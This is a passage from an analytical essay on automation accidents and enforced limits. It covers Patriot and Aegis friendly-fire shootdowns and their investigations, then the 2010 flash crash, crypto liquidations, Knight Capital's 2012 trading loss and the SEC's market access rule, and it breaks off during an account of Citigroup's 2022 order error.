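- Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier training exercises.
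- Batteries, ships and radar aircraft could not reliably share what they knew, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

The panel thought the last of these would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition sorties (flights by a single aircraft) in 30 days.

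Those numbers make even a good classifier unreliable. Suppose that it recognises every real missile and mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It then raises about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so about 4 of 13 alarms are false. If it mistakes one sortie in 1,000, there are 41 false alarms, and 41 of 50 are false. In general,

share of alarms that are false = *Ne* / (*Ne* + *M*),

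where *N* is the number of friendly sorties, *e* is the chance of mistaking one for a missile, and *M* is the number of real missiles.

| Friendly sorties mistaken for a missile | False alarms | Real alarms | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 0.4 | 9 | 4% |

To bring the share of false alarms down to 1%, the system could mistake only about one sortie in 450,000. But in the kind of war that the automatic mode was meant for, with 500 incoming missiles and 1,000 friendly sorties, even the worst classifier in the table would raise only one false alarm among 501. An operator would be right to trust it almost completely. Automatic firing would be sensible in that war, but reckless with the same machine and error rate in a war where friendly sorties vastly outnumber missiles.

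The calculation is rough. Many sorties never came near a battery, while others flew past several, and the Defense Science Board put the number of possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions. The number of real missiles is also debatable. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that crews chose not to fire at six more Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land. Counting those as real alarms lowers the middle figure in the table from 31% to about 21%.

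Two of the 11 engagements by US batteries (18%) destroyed friendly aircraft. That average understates the error rate for some alarms. All nine successful engagements were against ballistic missiles, and the only target that US batteries engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case is too few to give a rate, but it suggests that crews needed to be much more suspicious of the anti-radiation missile symbol than of the ballistic missile symbol.

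### Approving what nobody can check

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people do this badly. Automation had turned operators into monitors, who had little to do for long periods and then had to grasp an unfamiliar situation at once.

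The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had set out the underlying argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, including rare emergencies. People then lose the skills they need for those emergencies because they no longer practise them. Bainbridge also argued that if engineers install a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, the person watching it cannot check each decision in time and can judge only whether the output looks acceptable.

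Firing looked acceptable to the crew facing the Tornado. The symbol, the flight path and the missing IFF reply were all consistent with a missile, and the crew had a minute to decide and no other source of information. If they had been required to press a button to fire, they would have had the authority to refuse but still no reason to use it.

Poor training made this worse. Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the Army neither fully fixed the problem nor taught crews about it. Crews practised fixed drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. According to Hawley, the Army's board of inquiry concluded that the system was too lethal for crews with so little training. If a crew always accepts the computer's recommendation, the system is in practice fully automatic, whichever mode it is in.

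Hawley had a stake in this conclusion because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But he wrote the paper 11 years before the accidents, and a senior member of the Army's investigating team told him that it had predicted everything that happened. Hawley goes further than the other investigators. He considers it close to unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system reliably, and he regards the shootdowns as normal accidents in Perrow's sense. The nine successful interceptions count against any simple remedy, because crews achieved them by trusting a fast machine and might have let a missile through if they had doubted every track.

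### The Vincennes, where people misread a machine that was right

Leaving the decision to fire to people rather than machines may not prevent friendly fire, as the case of the USS Vincennes shows. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computerised combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft and guided missiles. Aegis could fire automatically, but the captain made the decision to fire.

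The Navy's investigation, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing and transmitting a civilian IFF code. Crew members nevertheless told the captain, who had the authority to fire, that it was descending towards the ship, and one of them linked it to a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The investigators blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. The equipment was also partly at fault, since the large displays did not show altitude and the crew had to read it from smaller screens.

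The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries both had permission to kill within minutes on a doubtful identification. Authority still explains the harm, whether a captain or a computer holds it, so requiring human approval is not enough to prevent it.

### Was better classification the real remedy?

The Tornado inquiry is the strongest evidence for the rival view that the machines needed to be better at telling friend from foe. The RAF's board concluded that a working Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the misclassification and the shot. Tighter criteria would probably have prevented them too. Neither remedy requires taking authority away from Patriot, and both would have helped a human operator as much as a computer.

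The F/A-18 is a harder case for this view. If Hawley's later account is right, the computer was tracking something that did not exist, rather than mistaking a jet for a missile. The remedy would then have been to filter out the interference, since a better way of telling jets from missiles would not have helped. Semi-automatic mode would have required another decision before launch, but it might not have saved White either. If operators in three places believed they were looking at an Iraqi missile, one of them might well have approved the shot.

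The base rate also limits what better classification can achieve on its own. A tenfold improvement, from one error in 10,000 sorties to one in 100,000, would cut the expected number of false alarms from about four to 0.4, but would still leave roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one over the campaign. Whether that alarm kills anyone depends on who or what may fire, and on how much time and information they have. Although better classification matters, the best case for changing Patriot's authority is therefore that classification will never be perfect.

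The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, made the most drastic change after the second shootdown by barring the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Patriots launched no more missiles in the campaign, and so caused no more friendly fire. But there were no more ballistic missiles to stop either, which Hawley attributes to luck. Approval often takes longer than a missile's flight allows, so the same rule could have been disastrous in a heavier attack.

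### What the Army and the Pentagon changed

The Defense Science Board recommended that the military fix Mode 4, improve data sharing and give operators more control over Patriot's major actions. The RAF's commander wanted an IFF check with a ground controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

Hawley credits the Army with accepting that the system can be wrong. The Army added oversight to the decisions that lead to a launch, and trainers now show crews incidents like those of 2003 and teach them to question the computer's classifications. As of 2017, though, the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and operators still moved on before they became truly proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. The Air Force still held authority over Patriot shots.

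The Pentagon's general policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The 2023 text requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Some provisions seem to respond to the F/A-18 accident. Operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

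The directive requires senior officials to approve most new weapons that can select and engage targets without further human input, once before development and again before use. It exempts several categories, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the targets are objects such as missiles rather than people. A Patriot battery protecting a base closely fits that description. The exemption makes sense when seconds matter, but it excludes the type of weapon with the best-known record of such accidents from the extra scrutiny.

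Hawley was sceptical of this approach even before the revision. Air defence systems had operated for about 20 years under a similar requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In Hawley's experience, officials considered the requirement met if somebody was sitting at the console.

### The Red Sea, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the ships with drones and missiles, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles. The first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second passed within one or two aircraft lengths of another jet.

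The Gettysburg is the same class of ship as the Vincennes and also has Aegis, but its equipment gave the crew worse information than the Vincennes crew had. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated failures of IFF and of Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The sailors on watch did not know IFF was not working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar. The jets appeared as "unknown" rather than "friendly", according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), and the crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

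The Navy's investigation held the captain responsible for the decision to fire. The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites mainly human factors: too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a crew that did not challenge its captain forcefully enough. The cruiser had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the 45 days before the accident.

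The order to cease fire was also slow to come. Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the officer supervising the watch for the carrier's group did not give it for almost five minutes. The second missile was in the air within about a minute of the first.

Automation therefore contributed through faulty identification, and the published findings do not attribute the launches to an automatic firing mode. The Navy found that the IFF problem affected ships well beyond the Gettysburg. It has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and has started 15 training initiatives. Like the Patriot investigators two decades earlier, it concluded that both the equipment and its operators had to improve.

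### Kuwait, March 2026

Much less is certain about the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait on 1 March 2026, US time, during the war with Iran. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, confirms that Kuwaiti air defences shot the aircraft down by mistake during an Iranian attack. All six crew members survived.

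Many people took "air defences" to mean ground-based missiles. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) considered a Patriot the more likely cause and used the incident to warn about automated weapons. But The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed a single piloted Kuwaiti F/A-18. Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, examined unconfirmed video that appears to show a fighter close to one of the F-15Es, and judged that the fighter had probably used short-range, heat-seeking missiles. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that someone might fire one such missile by accident, but not three.

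Binnie (2026) wrote in *Iran conflict 2026* that the claim about the Kuwaiti jet was still uncorroborated in June. Iranian pilots said on state television that month that their own low-level raid had confused the defenders, which is plausible but also suits them. If the jet was responsible, a person fired, and any automated error would have to be in the information the pilot received. There is no good evidence that an automatic weapon made the decision, so the Kuwait incident does not yet belong with the Patriot cases of 2003.

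The same caution applies to an American F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. CENTCOM's preliminary assessment is that incorrect targeting by another US aircraft caused the loss, but investigators have not yet explained how the targeting error happened (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*).

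## The flash crash of 2010 and later market cascades

In the Patriot accidents, one weapon system fired at one aircraft by mistake. Financial markets instead involve thousands of programs, belonging to different firms, that trade with one another. Each program has its owner's permission to trade, but nobody authorises their combined activity, and prices can collapse even when nearly all of them follow their instructions.

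### Program trading in October 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6%, still its worst day in percentage terms. Many large investors were using portfolio insurance, in which a fund follows a formula for selling stock index futures (contracts whose value follows an index of shares) as the market falls. These sales pushed futures below the price of the shares. Other firms bought the cheap futures and used computers to sell baskets of shares at once, known as program trading. This spread the fall from the futures market in Chicago to the New York Stock Exchange, and lower share prices then triggered more futures sales under the formula.

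Economists still dispute how much of the crash this loop explains, partly because markets abroad with little program trading also fell steeply. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady recommended circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too far. The first American version, in October 1988, required the stock market to close for an hour after a 250-point fall in the Dow and for two hours after a 400-point fall. A circuit breaker is an enforced limit because the exchange stops matching orders, whatever orders the traders' programs send.

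### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

By 2:30 p.m. Eastern time on 6 May 2010, worries about Greek debt had pulled the Dow down about 2.5%. Standing offers to buy the E-mini, an electronically traded future on the S&P 500 index of large US companies, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. These figures come from a joint report by staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of the report's summary.

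At 2:32 p.m. the fund company Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against further falls. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly the sale finished.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. They built up a holding of about 3,300, then sold about 2,000 from 2:41 through 2:44. In those four minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of all volume, and the E-mini fell about 3%. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 they traded another 27,000, mostly with each other, and the price fell a further 1.7%. Buy orders for only about 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the morning's level.

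At 2:45:28 the exchange's computer paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. A safeguard called Stop Logic halts trading when a chain of stop orders would move the price more than six index points. Stop orders are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, and an auction then set a new starting price. The E-mini began to recover almost at once. Waddell & Reed's program kept selling into the rising market until about 2:51.

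Many individual shares fell furthest after the futures had begun to recover. The sudden fall triggered pauses that trading firms had built into their own systems. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, and many firms offered to buy less or withdrew altogether. Market makers, which commit to quoting prices for both buying and selling, had met that duty with "stub quotes", token offers such as one cent that nobody expected to use. Once the real offers disappeared, automatic sell orders traded against the stub quotes. Accenture's shares went from $39.98 to one cent and back to $39.51 in about four minutes. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 p.m. The exchanges cancelled them after the close, and the main indices finished about 3% down.

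### How volume fed the selling

Under a rule to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume, a program sells 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 change hands. If fast traders then pass contracts among themselves until the minute's volume reaches 50,000, the program sells 4,500, even though no new investor has arrived to buy them. In the 15 seconds before the pause, fast traders traded 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. Under the 9% rule, those trades alone would require about 2,400 more sales.

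A simple model shows when this becomes unstable. Let *B* be the volume that would occur each minute without the program, and let *k* be the number of contracts that change hands for every one the program sells, counting the first sale and all the resales. Then

next minute's volume = *B* + 0.09*k* × this minute's volume.

If *k* is below about 11, volume settles at *B* / (1 − 0.09*k*). Above that, volume grows every minute until the program has sold everything.

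| Trades per contract sold (*k*) | Volume a minute, if *B* is 10,000 | Program's sales a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 11,000 | about 990 |
| 5 | about 18,200 | about 1,640 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 9,000 |
| 12 | keeps growing | keep growing |

The real market was more complicated than the model, and much of the volume was unrelated to Waddell & Reed. But the model shows how a rule that looks modest at 9% can become dangerous because of how other people's programs trade the contracts.

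The same company had made a sale at least as large within the previous 12 months. That time it combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May the whole order took about 20 minutes. The market was under more strain in 2010, so the two sales aren't fully comparable, but the difference suggests that letting the program sell without regard to price mattered. The program could have enforced a minimum price without being more intelligent, since that only requires comparing two numbers.

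### What the trading records show

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) used confidential records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They looked for intermediaries, accounts that bought and sold all day but ended each day holding little. They labelled the 16 busiest "High Frequency Traders" and the rest "Market Makers". They sorted the accounts using only the earlier three days, to avoid defining the groups by their conduct in the crash.

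High Frequency Traders held at most about 4,000 contracts and Market Makers at most 1,500. Their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000, while the order was to sell 75,000. Both groups were in business to resell the contracts they bought, and neither had an obligation in this market to keep buying.

Kirilenko and colleagues tested, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with prices. While prices fell, this relationship changed for the Market Makers but not significantly for the High Frequency Traders. The High Frequency Traders' programs, the busiest in the market, were therefore behaving much as they had on the three previous days. This makes a malfunction an unlikely explanation.

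The High Frequency Traders were skilled at anticipating price changes. They tended to buy in the second before prices rose and sell in the second before they fell. In ordinary trading they made about 34% of purchases in which the buyer accepted an existing offer, but 58% of the last such purchases before the asking price rose. This skill helped them avoid holding inventory when prices moved against them, but it did not increase the amount they were willing to hold.

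The crash needed very little intelligence from anyone. The seller's program multiplied volume by 9%, the intermediaries kept their holdings small, and the stop orders and stub quotes worked as their owners had set them to, all of which was permitted. Limits on each firm's own orders, such as those in the SEC's market access rule, adopted later in 2010, don't directly prevent a collapse that arises between firms. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) simulates a market with two fast traders and a third trader who represents everyone else. In that market, large sell orders could cause a crash without any news about the companies.

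The records cover only completed trades, so they don't show orders that traders placed and then cancelled. The regulators based part of their account on an early version of this study, so the two don't independently confirm each other.

### Was the seller's order really to blame?

CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, objected that the order was legitimate and unremarkable. The order made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. More than half of it went through while prices were rising. Waddell & Reed, quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, also defended the order, saying that the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily.

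Both companies had reputations to protect, but their numbers still need to be addressed. The figure of under 5% can be consistent with the program's 9% target, because the program based its sales on the previous minute's volume. Whenever volume doubled from one minute to the next, its sales would be only 4.5% of the current minute's volume.

Total volume is a poor measure of an order's weight when the same contracts are circulating among fast traders. It is better to compare the order with the net trading of investors who were changing how much they held. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the sellers among them sold over 80,000 more contracts than they bought, while the buyers bought only about 50,000 net. Waddell & Reed's program sold 35,000 contracts, so removing it would, on paper, eliminate the gap of 30,000. Buyers would have behaved differently at higher prices, so this doesn't prove that the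 order caused the crash, but it does show that the order was large relative to these investors' net trading.

CME Group's objection does show that the order alone cannot explain the crash. A market with as many buyers as there had been that morning might well have absorbed it. In his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit".

### Spoofing by Navinder Sarao

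In April 2015 the CFTC accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in west London, of contributing to the conditions that led to the crash (CFTC, 2015). Sarao practiced spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, to make others believe that supply or demand is greater than it is. One of his programs placed about five large sell orders a few steps above the market price. When the price moved, the program moved the orders too, usually within half a second, to keep them from being filled.

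Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. In the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he admitted switching on this program about 14 times on 6 May. While it ran, its orders averaged over 20% of the sell side of the order book. He did not admit there that he caused the crash, though he also agreed to admit the CFTC's allegations in the civil case (CFTC, 2016). He had made at least $12.8 million from spoofing over about five years. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after prosecutors praised his cooperation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

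Aldrich and colleagues tested the theory that Sarao's orders caused the crash, using the full order book for 34 trading days. Adding sell orders for 2,400 contracts at the distance from the market price that Sarao favoured was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points over the next five seconds (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). The E-mini fell about 500 basis points before the pause, about 37,000 times as much. They could not rule out that a program watching for imbalances between buy and sell orders reacted badly that afternoon. But Sarao switched on the same order-placing program about 3,650 times during his scheme, and this was the only flash crash of its size, so his orders were not enough by themselves to cause it.

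Sarao was the only participant who acted outside his permissions. His orders were illegal, so he had no authority to place them, but the exchange's computers accepted them like any others.

### A broken link between markets

A third explanation concerns arbitrage, buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive, which normally keeps prices in related markets close together. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, offer what they call suggestive evidence that arbitrage broke down, so that a seller in the E-mini market could reach only the buyers in that market. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen estimates that this cost the large seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, which would make it a victim of the crash as well as a possible cause.

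The timing of the breakdown in arbitrage fits the later part of the crash better than the start. Menkveld and Yueshen date it to about 2:44:27, roughly a minute before the pause, when the E-mini had been falling steeply for about three minutes. The markets had not lost contact, since Aldrich and colleagues found that Nasdaq orders were still responding to Chicago prices within seven or eight milliseconds. They suspect that arbitrage firms had reached their risk limits. If so, sensible limits at individual firms helped cut the connection that was spreading the selling across the wider market.

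The explanations are compatible. A thin market, a large sell order executed without regard to price, and traders who could take on few more contracts are enough to explain the fall in futures, and the failure of arbitrage probably deepened it. The evidence that Sarao contributed is much weaker.

### Halts for the market and bands for single shares

No market-wide circuit breaker triggered on 6 May because the Dow fell by slightly less than the 10% then required. Under the rules at the time, even a 10% fall would not have halted trading after 2:30.

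Regulators have since tightened the market-wide circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too far. If the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close by 3:25 p.m., trading in all US shares now stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall by that time also stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day. The 7% threshold would have stopped trading during the 2010 crash.

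For single shares, the SEC first introduced a five-minute pause after a price move of 10% within five minutes. That pause began only after a bad trade had occurred, whereas its replacement from 2013, limit up-limit down, blocks the trade. It sets a band around a share's average price over the last five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. If Accenture has averaged $40, trades can take place only between $38 and $42, so an offer of one cent can't be filled. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

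### Do halts help?

The five-second pause in 2010 is the most famous example of a trading halt that seemed to work. The E-mini's price began to recover immediately afterwards, and the regulators' staff concluded that the pause gave traders time to reassess. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure. For about eight minutes after the pause, Nasdaq orders stopped responding to Chicago prices, and the widest gaps between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index also opened after the pause. They also noticed that the recovery coincided with a change in how late trade reports were labelled. A single event isn't enough to separate the effect of the pause from the effect of that change.

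The pauses inside individual firms worsened the fall in share prices that day. Each pause protected the firm that made it, but when many firms stopped trading at once, the shares lost their buyers while sell orders kept arriving. An exchange-wide pause stops both buying and selling and lets orders build up until they can be matched at one price.

Price bands had their hardest early test on 24 August 2015, when shares plunged at the opening after heavy falls in China. The Dow lost almost 1,100 points within minutes. SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares). The bands prevented a repeat of the one-cent trades, but some funds fell far below the value of the shares they owned, in part because traders could not price a fund reliably while many of its holdings were paused or had not yet opened. Exchanges later changed the rules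 to extend a pause if buyers and sellers are still badly out of balance.

Market-wide halts have a mixed record too. In January 2016 China introduced one that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. It closed the market twice in its first week, the second time within half an hour of the opening, and regulators suspended it. The two thresholds were so close together that after the first halt investors had good reason to sell before the second. In March 2020, during the first wave of the pandemic, 7% falls triggered the American halt on four days, but the market never fell the 13% needed to trigger a second halt. That is encouraging, though nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

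Past experience suggests that trading halts work better when they cover connected markets together and leave a wide gap between thresholds. They help most when buyers are temporarily scarce, as in 2010. When investors have real reasons to sell, a halt mostly delays the fall.

### Automatic selling in crypto markets, October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges have no common trading halt. On 10 October 2025 President Donald Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and crypto prices dropped sharply. Over the following 24 hours exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of customers' positions, the largest total the data company CoinGlass had recorded. That figure measures the size of the positions, so customers' losses were smaller.

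Many of these customers held positions larger than their collateral. With $10,000 of collateral, a trader can control $100,000 of bitcoin, and a 10% fall in the price wipes out the collateral. The exchange could be left with any further loss, so its software sells the position before that point, perhaps after a 9% fall. The sale lowers the price, which can trigger the sale of another customer's position. The software does not need to forecast prices or exercise judgement, and customers agree to let it sell when they open an account.

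Some exchanges also ran short of buyers for the positions they were closing. They then used auto-deleveraging, forcibly closing profitable trades on the other side. A trader who had bet on a fall to protect other holdings could lose that protection during the crash.

Price differences between exchanges added to the losses. USDe, a digital token designed to stay close to one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, while trading much nearer a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued customers' collateral using prices on its own market, so customers who had pledged USDe could lose their positions because of the low price there. Binance later changed its method and paid about $280 million in compensation.

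No authority could pause all the exchanges together, and a single exchange that stopped alone would have trapped its customers while prices kept moving elsewhere. American exchanges had cancelled extreme trades in 2010, but these exchanges had no common rule for doing so. Removing the software's power to sell would leave the exchange, and eventually its other customers, to cover the losses of traders who could not pay. Slower liquidation, larger collateral requirements and prices drawn from several exchanges would reduce the danger, but each makes borrowing less attractive, and an exchange that adopts them alone may lose business to its rivals.

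## Knight Capital in 2012 and limits on automated market access

In 2012, a faulty program at a single firm, Knight Capital, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The firm accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In the 2010 crash, by contrast, losses spread between firms whose programs mostly did what their owners had set them to do. Most of what is known about the Knight accident comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order that the firm accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

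### Old code on the eighth server

Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a scheme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part.

The new code replaced an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It reused Power Peg's flag, the setting that told the router which function to run. Setting the flag to "yes" ran the new function on servers that had the new code, but ran Power Peg on servers that didn't.

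Power Peg originally relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the router once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. After the move, the counter no longer stopped Power Peg when an order was filled. This did no harm for seven years because Power Peg was not in use.

Starting on 27 July 2012, Knight's staff installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one server. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

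At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began e-mailing a group of staff about a SMARS error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg on 212 customer orders and kept sending orders for each one, regardless of how many shares it had already traded. This produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 19,000 per customer order. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customer orders were complete but did not send this information to SMARS.

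Staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The flag then triggered Power Peg on those servers too. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others, which left it owing shares it did not own.

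### A $2 million limit that blocked nothing

The unwanted trades went into the 33 Account, which temporarily held trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account's gross position, which counts shares owned and shares owed together. But it had not connected the limit to the system that sent orders, so the router had far more authority in practice than the limit gave it on paper, and it kept trading after the account passed $2 million.

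Senior staff saw the position growing soon after the market opened. Their monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so anyone watching had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell which source these trades had come from.

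A rough calculation shows how soon a connected limit would have acted. The final gross position was $3.5 billion plus $3.15 billion, and 45 minutes is 2,700 seconds, so the position grew on average by

$6.65 billion / 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second.

At that pace the account would have reached $2 million in about 0.8 seconds. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of its position, and the table applies that percentage to several possible limits.

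| Limit on the position | Time to reach it | Loss at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
| $20 million | 8 seconds | $1.4 million |
| $200 million | 81 seconds | $14 million |
| $2 billion | 13.5 minutes | $140 million |

This estimate assumes that the position grew steadily from zero, that all of it was in the 33 Account, and that new trades would have stopped as soon as it reached the limit. The pace varied, because removing the good code added faulty orders partway through. If trading began at a tenth of the average pace, the account would have taken about eight seconds to reach $2 million. Orders already on their way to an exchange could also have pushed the position past the limit. Even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, a connected limit would have stopped the router within seconds.

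Limits also block legitimate orders. The 33 Account held several kinds of position, so it might have passed $2 million on a busy but normal morning. SMARS handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, and stopping it would have left customers waiting while prices moved. But a $200 million limit would have caused far fewer false stops and still kept the loss to around $14 million. The SEC also suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, a check that would rarely stop a legitimate order.

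Better quality control could have prevented the accident. The SEC thought a second technician could have spotted the missed server, and a retest in 2005 could have found the missing counter. These remedies make the software more reliable, so the accident is partly a case of poor capability. But they catch only the faults that somebody thinks to look for. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks accidentally used test data to generate live price quotes. It fixed that system without asking what would stop erroneous orders from its other systems. An enforced limit would have contained the loss in 2012 even though nobody foresaw the cause.

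### Rule 15c3-5, clause by clause

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of accident in November 2010. It covers brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection, as the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) explains. The text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), has six clauses:

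- **(a)** defines market access and the regulatory requirements that the rule covers.
- **(b)** requires a documented system of controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access.
- **(c)** sets out the controls. The firm must reject orders that would take it or a customer over a preset credit or capital threshold. It must also reject orders that exceed sensible limits on price or size, or that look like duplicates. Other controls must keep unauthorised people off the system, check legal requirements before an order goes out, and send immediate reports of trades to surveillance staff.
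- **(d)** keeps these controls under the firm's "direct and exclusive control". It may hand some of the legal checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker or dealer, but it remains responsible for them.
- **(e)** requires the firm to review the controls at least once a year. The chief executive must certify annually that they comply with the rule and that the review took place.
- **(f)** lets the SEC grant exemptions.

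Clause (c) requires the firm to enforce the limit by rejecting orders that exceed it before they reach the market, so a warning after the trade is not enough. Clause (d) deals with a problem that Saltzer and Schroeder raised in 1975, which is that a limit does not constrain anyone who can change it. Under this clause, a customer trading through a broker's connection cannot loosen the financial limits on its own orders.

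Knight had been required to comply with the rule since July 2011, or since that November for some requirements. Its compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule, but their review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not cover what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, rather than that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was an unnoticed drafting error.

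Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. Exchanges had already used the rule against two other firms, according to *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a client note by the law firm WilmerHale. The penalty was small compared with Knight's loss, which had already given the firm a much stronger reason to connect its limits.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order, May 2022

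A trading error at Citigroup in London ten years later shows the effect of having some enforced limits but not others. On 2 May 2022 a trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth over $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion.

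The trader checked a figure that should have shown the order's value. But a data feed was down, and the system used a price of −1. It therefore displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of $58 million.

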